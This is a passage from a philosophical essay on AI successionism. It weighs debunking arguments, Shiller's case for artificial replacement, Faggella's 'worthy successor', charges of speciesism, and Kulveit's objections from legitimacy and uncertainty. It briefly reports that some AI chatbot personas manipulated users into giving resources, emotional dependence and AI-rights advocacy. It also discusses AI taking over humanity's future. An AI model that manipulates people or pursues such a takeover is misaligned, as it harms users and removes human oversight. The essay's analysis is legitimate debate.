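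Yet Crisp has moved closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer for other reasons. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants throw away things of value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to who benefits. The first group seems less rational to him. A successionist could liken people who prefer a worse future because humans run it to the first group. But those people do have a reason, which is that it is their future. The two sides disagree about whether that is a good reason.

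The best argument for impartiality holds even if debunking weakens impartial views somewhat. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, accept for the sake of argument that utilitarianism grew out of evolved feelings. They reply that rival moral theories stay closer to those feelings, so our confidence in the rivals should fall more. If so, evolutionary debunking would still favour impartial views over partial ones, though we can't say by how much. Kahane observes that people's opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to "suspiciously align" with their own moral views.

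This advantage would go only to successionists who care impartially about wellbeing, not to those who value Faggella's flame or share Verdon's interest in capturing energy. It also wouldn't protect anyone from the other explanations, because pride or guilt may partly explain a belief that evolution can't.

### Values that are simply ours

Debunking arguments challenge whether a belief tracks the truth, so they work only if there is a truth to track. Kahane says that people who use them in ethics often overlook this. The arguments seem to depend on objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Many philosophers hold instead that values come from what people ultimately care about. On their view, our deepest concerns don't have to match anything outside us, so it makes no sense to complain that evolution gave us the wrong ones.

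Debunking could do less damage to the case for keeping humans in charge. Someone might want us to decide our own future because it's ours, without claiming that the universe prefers human rule. Evolution may completely explain that wish without showing that it is mistaken. But a successionist who says that AI would be a better heir from what Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe" is making a claim about objective value, and has to explain how humans could have detected such value.

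Giving up objectivism is especially damaging for utilitarian successionists. Kahane thinks strict impartiality is very hard to defend if morality is built out of human feelings, since most people's feelings are far from impartial. He expects many people to find it more plausible to give up objective values and impartiality than to give up the badness of pain. Singer once told Kahane that he, Singer, would be inclined to give up objective values if he could find no other answer to evolutionary debunking.

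A successionist could retreat in the same way and say, "I just like the idea of AI inheriting the future." That escapes the debunking argument too, but it gives other people no reason to support a handover. People who don't share the taste can reasonably ask the successionist to leave their future alone.

But they are expressing a preference too. If human self-authorship is only something some people want, a builder who doesn't want it has no reason yet to stop building. To say that the builder mustn't take away other people's future, they need a principle about how to treat people who want different things. That principle may be a good one, and most people probably accept it, but it is meant to bind everyone, so they face the same questions as the successionist.

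The retreat also gives only partial protection from debunking. Many beliefs about succession concern facts, such as whether AI systems would be conscious or would treat us well, and wishful thinking can distort those beliefs whatever the nature of values. And if Schechter is right that wishes can be debunked directly, the wish for humans to stay in charge is still open to debunking.

A modest wish for humans to shape their own future is harder to debunk than a grand claim that AI deserves the universe. But many successionists make more modest claims, and many of their opponents think handing over the future would be objectively terrible, which leaves them as open to debunking as anyone.

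### Putting numbers on both sides

Yeo suggests that his method could compare the best debunking argument against each of two opposing intuitions. The earlier example of the thinker and her conviction is easy to extend to this comparison.

Suppose that someone with no strong feelings about H listens to a successionist, who is convinced that H is true, and an opponent, who is convinced that it is false. The two formed their views independently. Without any distortion, the successionist's testimony would multiply the odds of H by four, and the opponent's would divide them by four. As before, q is the chance that an off-track process produced a person's conviction. The higher q is, the less that person's testimony changes the odds.

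The table gives the listener's final confidence in H from three different starting points.

| q for the successionist | q for the opponent | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 15% | 42% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 26% | 58% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If the two sides' convictions are equally likely to be distorted, the listener ends up where they started. Someone who began at 50% ends up at 42% if the successionist's conviction is more likely to be distorted, and at 58% if the opponent's is. Which side loses more depends on the difference between the two values of q, and nobody has measured either.

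We could easily choose values that suit us. Giving successionists a q of 0.9 because we think successionism is obviously wrong, for example, would assume the answer. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* compared its explanation of successionism with the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people worry about AI risk partly because they enjoy feeling that they have a secret, momentous insight. The commenter found neither explanation clearly more convincing unless you had already decided which belief was false.

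The starting probability also matters much more than the difference in distortion. Two listeners who begin at 20% and 80% still disagree strongly in every row. Yeo treats the starting probability as an assumption that both sides of an argument will grant. Starting at 50% is natural when nothing favours either answer, but a committed utilitarian and a committed humanist would probably both say that something does.

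Debunking both sides doesn't necessarily let each return to its starting point and carry on. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest something similar to such a cancellation for theories of wellbeing. If evolution can explain all of the theories, they argue, we can't prefer one on the ground that it alone escapes debunking. Kahane replies with the case of cult members who disagree about why their leader is so great, and then learn that they admire the leader only because someone brainwashed them all. They should conclude that they have no reason to think the leader is great, rather than resume their argument.

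Whether the people arguing about succession are in this position depends on where their starting points came from. If a listener's 80% is an older conviction with the same suspicious cause, the listener has to give it up too. If it rests on evidence about AI systems, or on an argument that others can check, the listener may keep it and should be able to show that evidence or argument to the other side.

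Crisp thinks that philosophers who disagree with people as capable as themselves should suspend judgment. Their own view will still seem true to them, but they should stop assuming that it is, and spend more time trying to understand the other side than persuading it. That is good advice for academic debate, but AI companies will keep building AI while the debate continues.

### Acting on what is left

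Mogensen and MacAskill ask what people should do when debunking has weakened their moral beliefs but they still have to act. They think a debunking argument should never reduce our confidence in a moral theory to zero, because we can't be sure the argument is sound and new evidence might still support the theory.

They assume that we should act under moral uncertainty roughly as we do under other kinds of uncertainty. That means scoring each option under each moral theory, weighting the scores by our confidence in the theories, and choosing the option with the highest total. Some philosophers reject this method and think we should follow the theory we find most likely.

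In their example, a villain will electrocute two people unless you electrocute one. Refusing is right under a theory based on rights, and electrocuting the one person is right under utilitarianism. Under each theory, the right option gets 25 points and the other gets 5. If pain doesn't matter, each option gets 15.

| Your confidence | Electrocute one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 70% rights, 30% utilitarianism | 11 | 19 |
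| 30% rights, 70% utilitarianism | 19 | 11 |
| The same, but only 30% sure that pain is bad | 16.2 | 13.8 |

An argument that debunks rights reverses the decision. An argument that debunks the badness of pain brings the totals closer together, but the option utilitarianism favours still has the higher total, because if pain doesn't matter, neither option is better. Mogensen and MacAskill conclude that utilitarianism can keep or even gain practical importance when debunking weakens it, as long as debunking weakens the rival theories more.

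The same reasoning applies to succession. Someone who works through all the debunking arguments may begin to suspect that nothing about the future matters. That suspicion shouldn't influence their choice, because it favours neither humans nor AI. They should go by whatever confidence they still have, however little, in the views that do favour one or the other.

But the result changes if one side's objection doesn't depend on wellbeing. Mogensen and MacAskill also consider a theory on which electrocuting people without their consent violates their rights even if it does them no harm. On that theory, refusing scores higher than electrocuting even if pain doesn't matter. With 70% confidence in utilitarianism but only 10% confidence that pain is bad, refusing scores 15.95 overall and electrocuting scores 14.05.

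Many people object to succession because they think it would be wrong to take away humanity's say in its future, even if everyone lived comfortably afterwards. Utilitarian successionists rely entirely on beliefs about wellbeing, so doubts about those beliefs weaken their case more than they weaken this objection. Evolutionary doubts about loyalty and rights weaken the objection more. To say which kind of doubt is larger, someone would have to put figures on both, and as Mogensen and MacAskill admit, slight changes to the figures can easily change the answer.

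### When a choice can't be undone

People may have a reason to wait regardless of where anyone's wishes came from. If they keep control, they can still hand it over later, but they probably can't get it back once they've given it to AI systems more powerful than they are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that succession would make the future 100 points better than human rule if H is true and 100 points worse if H is false. Suppose also that people could find out whether H is true by waiting. Someone who is 80% confident in H expects to gain 60 points by handing over now. If they wait, and then hand over only if H turns out to be true, they expect to gain 80 points, minus any loss from the delay. So even this fairly confident successionist should accept a delay that loses up to 20 points.

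If debunking lowers their confidence to 50%, they should accept a delay that loses up to 50 points. If debunking raises an opponent's confidence in H from 20% to 50%, the opponent still has no reason to hand over now, since the expected gain is zero, but has more reason to find out whether H is true. Becoming less sure of their views should therefore make both sides more willing to wait, even though their opinions move in opposite directions.

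A successionist can dispute the assumptions. Waiting has no value if people learn nothing from it, and philosophers haven't settled what makes a life go well after more than two thousand years of argument. Delay might also do great harm. People will die of diseases that AI might have cured, although AI could perhaps cure those without taking charge. And if the successors' lives would be as good as some utilitarians hope, every year without them is an enormous loss.

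Keeping humans in charge doesn't guarantee that the choice stays open either. Humans could destroy themselves in a war, or a dictator could use obedient AI systems to take permanent control. A less careful company could build a worse successor while everyone else waited, so people who want time to think would also need a way to stop that company.

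## Which arguments for and against succession are left standing?

You can't debunk a moral belief without making a moral assumption. *Debunking Arguments*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, gives the example of a drowning child you can save by putting $500 into a machine that works the rescue equipment. Suppose people think it is worse to keep the money when the child is in a pond beside them than when the child is in a distant country. A debunker makes the psychological claim that distance explains the difference, but also the ethical claim that distance doesn't matter morally.

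The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2016 that debunking a moral judgment starts a regress. The debunker relies on one moral judgment to discredit another. If the two are at all alike, doubts about the discredited judgment also apply to the one the debunker relies on, so the debunker has to check where that one came from. That check requires a third moral judgment, which needs checking too. Since the checking never ends, Rini concludes that the debunker's conclusion is never justified.

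The objection applies to some of each side's explanations of the other's views. Calling parental pride a distortion assumes that having made a mind is no reason to favour it. Someone who disagrees will say that pride is how makers notice that reason. Calling loyalty to humanity a bias assumes that someone's being human is no reason to side with them, which the two sides dispute.

Yeo argues in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* that debunkers can escape the regress challenge. His main example is an experiment in which people's verdicts on a runaway trolley depended on which other case they had read first. To call those verdicts unreliable, we only have to assume that the truth about a case doesn't depend on when we read about it. Rini had compared the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, who must be able to recognise spiders too. Yeo replies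 by imagining a cat that can see into two boxes, one holding a spider and the other a ball of dust. If it pounces on each box half the time, we can tell that it is bad at spotting spiders without knowing which box has the spider.

Even when doubts do spread, they may only weaken the debunking. Yeo uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

- D is how strongly the debunker's premise undermines the target belief.
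- S is how far doubts about the target spread to the judgments behind the premise.
- B is how much the premise depends on those judgments.

If the premise gains some support, the loop cancels a share of that gain equal to D × S × B. With Yeo's sample values of 0.5 for D and 0.7 for S, 65% of the gain remains even if B is 1. The debunking cancels itself completely only if all three numbers are 1.

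Yeo suggests that debunking works when we have enough reason to trust the judgments behind it, and more reason to trust them than the belief it attacks. Debunking arguments that appeal to prestige or resignation pass this test easily, because hardly anyone thinks that a particular engineer's fame, or the likelihood of succession, would make succession better. Parental pride and loyalty to humanity are harder cases, because people disagree about whether they are biases. To settle that, we need first-order arguments, which are about whether succession would be good, not why people think so.

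### Better lives than ours

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction. The argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including being conscious.
2. We can leave out defects such as ageing and cruelty, so these beings will have much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently.
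3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Humanity could die out in comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

Shiller concludes that, once we can build such beings, we should let our species end and leave our resources to them. Nobody would have to die early, because each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller wouldn't force this on anyone or stop people from having children, and calls it only the "good and decent" thing to do.

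The third premise is less strange than it looks. Most of us think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit. But such a large choice changes who is born, so the people who suffer from it would never have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that we harmed them. The choice seems wrong instead because we chose a worse future over a better one. Shiller argues that if we may not do that, it is hard to claim that we may pass up a much better future.

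None of this depends on a builder's pride or on giving up hope of stopping AI. People with no interest in machines might well accept the third premise. (It does need some view about what makes a life go well, and evolution may have shaped that.)

The fourth premise is weaker. Many people would count the end of humanity as an enormous loss. Shiller replies that attachments like this lead to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species. Even if this debunking argument is right, it doesn't make the loss small. A couple who long for a child and can't have one have lost something important to them, even though evolution explains the longing. The loss to us should be added to the three places Shiller names where sceptics might disagree with the argument.

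The second premise also describes beings designed for their own benefit. When critics say that hardship gives life depth, Shiller answers that we could give our creations exactly the right amount of it, including problems such as gambling. But companies design AI systems to be useful to customers, and the most useful system is very unlikely to also be the one with the best possible life.

Others object that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed, and points out that humans need a lot of space and farmland. Shiller allows that we might keep a token number of people in small communities for diversity. If so, the argument is mostly about who should get the resources. Those few people could still make the decisions, unless there were some other reason for AI to decide.

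### The charge of speciesism

When Page called Musk a speciesist, the argument behind the word was roughly this:

1. It is wrong to favour some beings over others because of a trait that doesn't matter morally, as racists and sexists do.
2. Being human is a trait of that kind.
3. People who want humans to stay in charge favour humans because they are human.

So it is wrong to want humans to stay in charge.

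Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, test something like the second premise by imagining a fire from which you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien with all the mental abilities of a person. They say you should save the alien. If the human is an ordinary conscious person, though, it seems permissible to save the human. Being human may therefore count for something, and they suggest this is because humans share the history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. But the reasons it gives us to favor humans are weak, and apply only after we have met our more serious duties to all persons, human or not.

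An evolutionary debunker would give little weight to the second verdict, since creatures like us would probably favour our own kind in a fire whether or not we should. The first verdict is harder to explain away because it goes against our own kind.

But even someone who accepts the second premise can reject the third. People may want humans to stay in charge because they don't trust the available AI systems, or because nobody has asked the public. They might object for the same reasons to a group of unelected humans who wanted to take over.

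The argument also doesn't show that equal concern for AI systems requires handing them control. A government can care about a foreigner's pain as much as a citizen's without letting foreigners run the country. If AI systems turned out to be persons, we would have to take their interests as seriously as our own, and perhaps give them a vote, but equality wouldn't justify taking the vote away from humans. However, software is easy to copy. If every copy had a vote, AI systems could soon outvote humans on everything, and a rule that sounded fair would lead to succession. Someone who believes in equality between all persons therefore has to decide how to count copies, and the charge of speciesism doesn't help with that.

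### A worthy successor

Faggella's argument about the flame and the torch has three premises: consciousness is the most precious thing in the universe, AI could spread it much further than humans can, and humans have no special claim to carry it. He concludes that we should let a worthy AI take over. Vox reports that he told the New York audience we could either tie our moral hopes forever "to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

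On Faggella's view, a worthy AI successor would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, a growth he calls "potentia". Being cleverer than us wouldn't be enough. By that standard, the researcher who accepted human extinction because AI has learned from human writing asked too little of a successor, since a library also contains human writing and isn't conscious.

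Almost everyone agrees that consciousness matters, so debunking does little to threaten that part of the first premise. The claim that consciousness matters more than anything else, whoever has it, is more vulnerable, because a love of grand stories or a religious hope could produce that intuition whether or not it was right. Samuel answers with the opposite intuition, that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us", but neither side has given the other much reason to change its mind.

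The criteria would also be hard to apply. Faggella hopes for kinds of value that we can't imagine, so we can't easily check whether a successor has them. An AI that only claimed to have them might look just as worthy.

If consciousness is precious, we have a reason to create more conscious beings, but not to get rid of the existing ones or take away their say. Faggella needs a further premise to justify replacing humans, such as Shiller's point that resources are limited. That might matter on Earth, but in a galaxy of billions of stars, humans could keep a planet or two without holding their successors back much.

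### Asking first

In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues against successionism directly, partly on grounds of legitimacy. The legitimacy argument needs two premises: that nobody may take away people's say in their own future without their agreement, and that most people don't agree. Kulveit says most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, and neither would make it right.

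Explaining why people want to keep their say does little to weaken this argument. A surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient's reason is silly. The first premise also doesn't express a preference for humans, so a successionist can accept it, and would welcome its protection if other people wanted to decide the successionist's future.

The second premise is probably true at the moment, although nobody has done a survey to check. It could stop being true, and Kulveit worries that AI manipulation would be the reason. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. Kulveit expects later systems to be better at manipulation and warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. If the public came to support succession, we would want to know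 what had changed people's minds.

It is also unclear how much agreement would be enough. If everyone had to agree, one person could block the change forever, and no government has met that standard. A bare majority seems too little to bind everyone permanently. Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all potential future humans and against the wishes of our ancestors. But many societies have already gone against their ancestors' wishes by giving up their kings and religions. The argument also seems to rule out the considered handover that Kulveit is willing to allow, because a later, wiser generation would still be choosing for its descendants and overruling its ancestors.

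If AI systems become persons, the rule about consent will protect them too, and they could fairly object that nobody asked whether they wanted humans in charge.

### What we might lose by mistake

Kulveit next argues that we shouldn't replace humanity now, because we don't understand consciousness, meaning or value well enough to know whether succession would be good. The answer depends on whether the successors would be conscious and would keep what is valuable about our lives. If we go ahead and turn out to be wrong, we may have irreversibly destroyed everything that matters.

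Shiller concedes much of this, calling it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever tell whether a machine was conscious. But Shiller also argues that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, a machine with the right structure should behave as we do. We already judge that other animals have experiences because of how they behave and what goes on inside them, so we would be under pressure to say the same of the machine. Sceptics who rely only on doubts about consciousness would have no argument left if a better theory removed those doubts.

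Our feelings are a poor guide to whether something is in pain. Yeo cites O'Neill's evidence that people attribute less pain to outsiders than to members of their own group. Yet people feel sympathy for robots when someone treats them violently, and some have risked their lives for one. This debunking argument doesn't depend on a disputed claim about ethics, because whether something is in pain is a question of fact. It is a reason not to be sure that a friendly chatbot has feelings, or that it can't have them because it seems so unlike us.

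The argument from ignorance depends less on suspect intuitions than any other argument here. But it supports delaying succession, not ruling it out for ever, and waiting has drawbacks. If some AI systems are already conscious, people may be mistreating them without knowing it. Kulveit, who wants humans to stay in charge, calls flat denials that AI could matter morally "unsound", and expects that arguments based on what AI can't do will fail as AI improves.

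### Loyalty to humanity

Many people would object to succession even if they were sure that the successors would be conscious and kind. Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends an attitude like theirs, though the essay is about animals and imaginary aliens and doesn't discuss AI. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. There is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important or unimportant.
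2. So things can matter only from a point of view that somebody has, and ours is a human one.
3. From our point of view, being human is already a reason for special concern. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

Williams concludes that we can favour humans without claiming that they matter more from a cosmic point of view, and without a deeper principle to justify it. Critics want to base moral concern on traits such as self-awareness instead of on being human, but he asks why those traits should matter. If they matter because we care about them, we care about being human too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the critic has gone back to the cosmic point of view.

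Williams then imagines aliens who are reasonable, benevolent and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would be making an ethical appeal to a kind of loyalty we already understand. He thinks the question left would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

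The utilitarian Peter Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove our species to prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if one did, he says, we should reject the instinct to back our own tribe.

Williams also attacks the imaginary observer many utilitarians use, who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He says that if we took on all that suffering, even for a moment, and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that he has forgotten about happiness. Grau defends Williams, arguing that nobody could stay sane while feeling so much pain, however much pleasure came with it. That may be true, but a judge can know how badly each victim was hurt without feeling every injury. Utilitarians can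 imagine an observer of that kind instead, so this part of Williams's case is weak.

Evolution easily explains this loyalty to humans, though the explanation does little to undermine it if our values don't have to match anything outside us. But Williams couldn't point to a mistake made by a successionist who cares no more about humans than about machines.

Two of Williams's remarks also make his essay less comfortable for opponents of succession. He notices that people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans are dominant now but would be subordinate after succession, so loyalty to humanity might look like bullying now and self-defence afterwards. He also says that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue back. He thinks it would be a serious mistake to take the same view of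 visitors who could. If AI systems become able to argue their own case as persons, humans may not be entitled to settle everything among themselves.

Another defence of humanity doesn't depend on loyalty. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something better. Pugh and colleagues imagine knocking down the Great Pyramid to build a finer one on the same spot. Many of us would refuse, even if we believed the new pyramid would be finer. Someone could grant that artificial beings would have better lives than ours and still reject Shiller's trade for the same reason.

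Cohen accepted that a big enough gain could outweigh this reason, and critics suspect that it is only status quo bias. But Cohen's principle would also protect AI successors, once they existed, from being replaced by something better, so it isn't special pleading for humans. A successionist who rejects the principle has to say that each worthy successor should step aside as soon as a worthier one comes along.

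### The successors we are likely to get

Even if Shiller is right about everything, it does not follow that people should hand over the future to the AI systems that companies are building. The successors Shiller describes have wonderful lives, and their makers chose every trait they have. Those Faggella describes are conscious and keep creating new kinds of value. The charge of speciesism applies only to AI systems with interests that people could neglect. Kulveit's complaint that successionists slide from "some succession might be good" to "the likely kind would be good" applies to all three arguments.

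To close the gap, a successionist needs the further premise that the systems that end up in charge if nobody prevents it will be conscious, live well and govern well. That is a forecast, so it needs evidence about how companies train AI and what they reward it for. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build good successors and doesn't try to show that we will. Kulveit contrasts a handover that a more competent humanity chooses after reflection with a "handover to moloch", which results from competition that nobody controls. Kulveit thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before any handover.

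This objection doesn't depend on feelings about humans or machines, so the debunking explanations don't affect it. But the same standard applies to Kulveit's side. The wise humanity that would think carefully before handing over its future is as hypothetical as Shiller's happy machines. Humans could govern themselves well, but they have nuclear weapons and a poor record, so they may not. A fair comparison would be between the AI rule and the human rule we are likely to get. Both are hard to predict, though we have some experience of human rule.

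### Where opponents agree

Some of these opponents agree more about what to do now than about what would be best. Faggella wants AI developers to hold off until a successor would be worthy. Sutton wants change to be voluntary. Shiller rejects replacing people against their wishes, and Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over its future. None of these positions supports a company releasing an untested successor against most people's wishes.

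Not all successionists would join them. Verdon, for example, wants to move quickly. Sutton's position is also awkward, because he says we shouldn't resist succession, but a change is voluntary only if people are free to refuse it.

The agreement would probably end if an AI passed every test of worthiness and most people still refused to hand over the future. Shiller would be disappointed, but admits that we might not be wrong to keep our species going. Kulveit's argument about legitimacy would require everyone to respect the refusal. Faggella would have to decide whether an AI may take over from people who won't hand over the future willingly.
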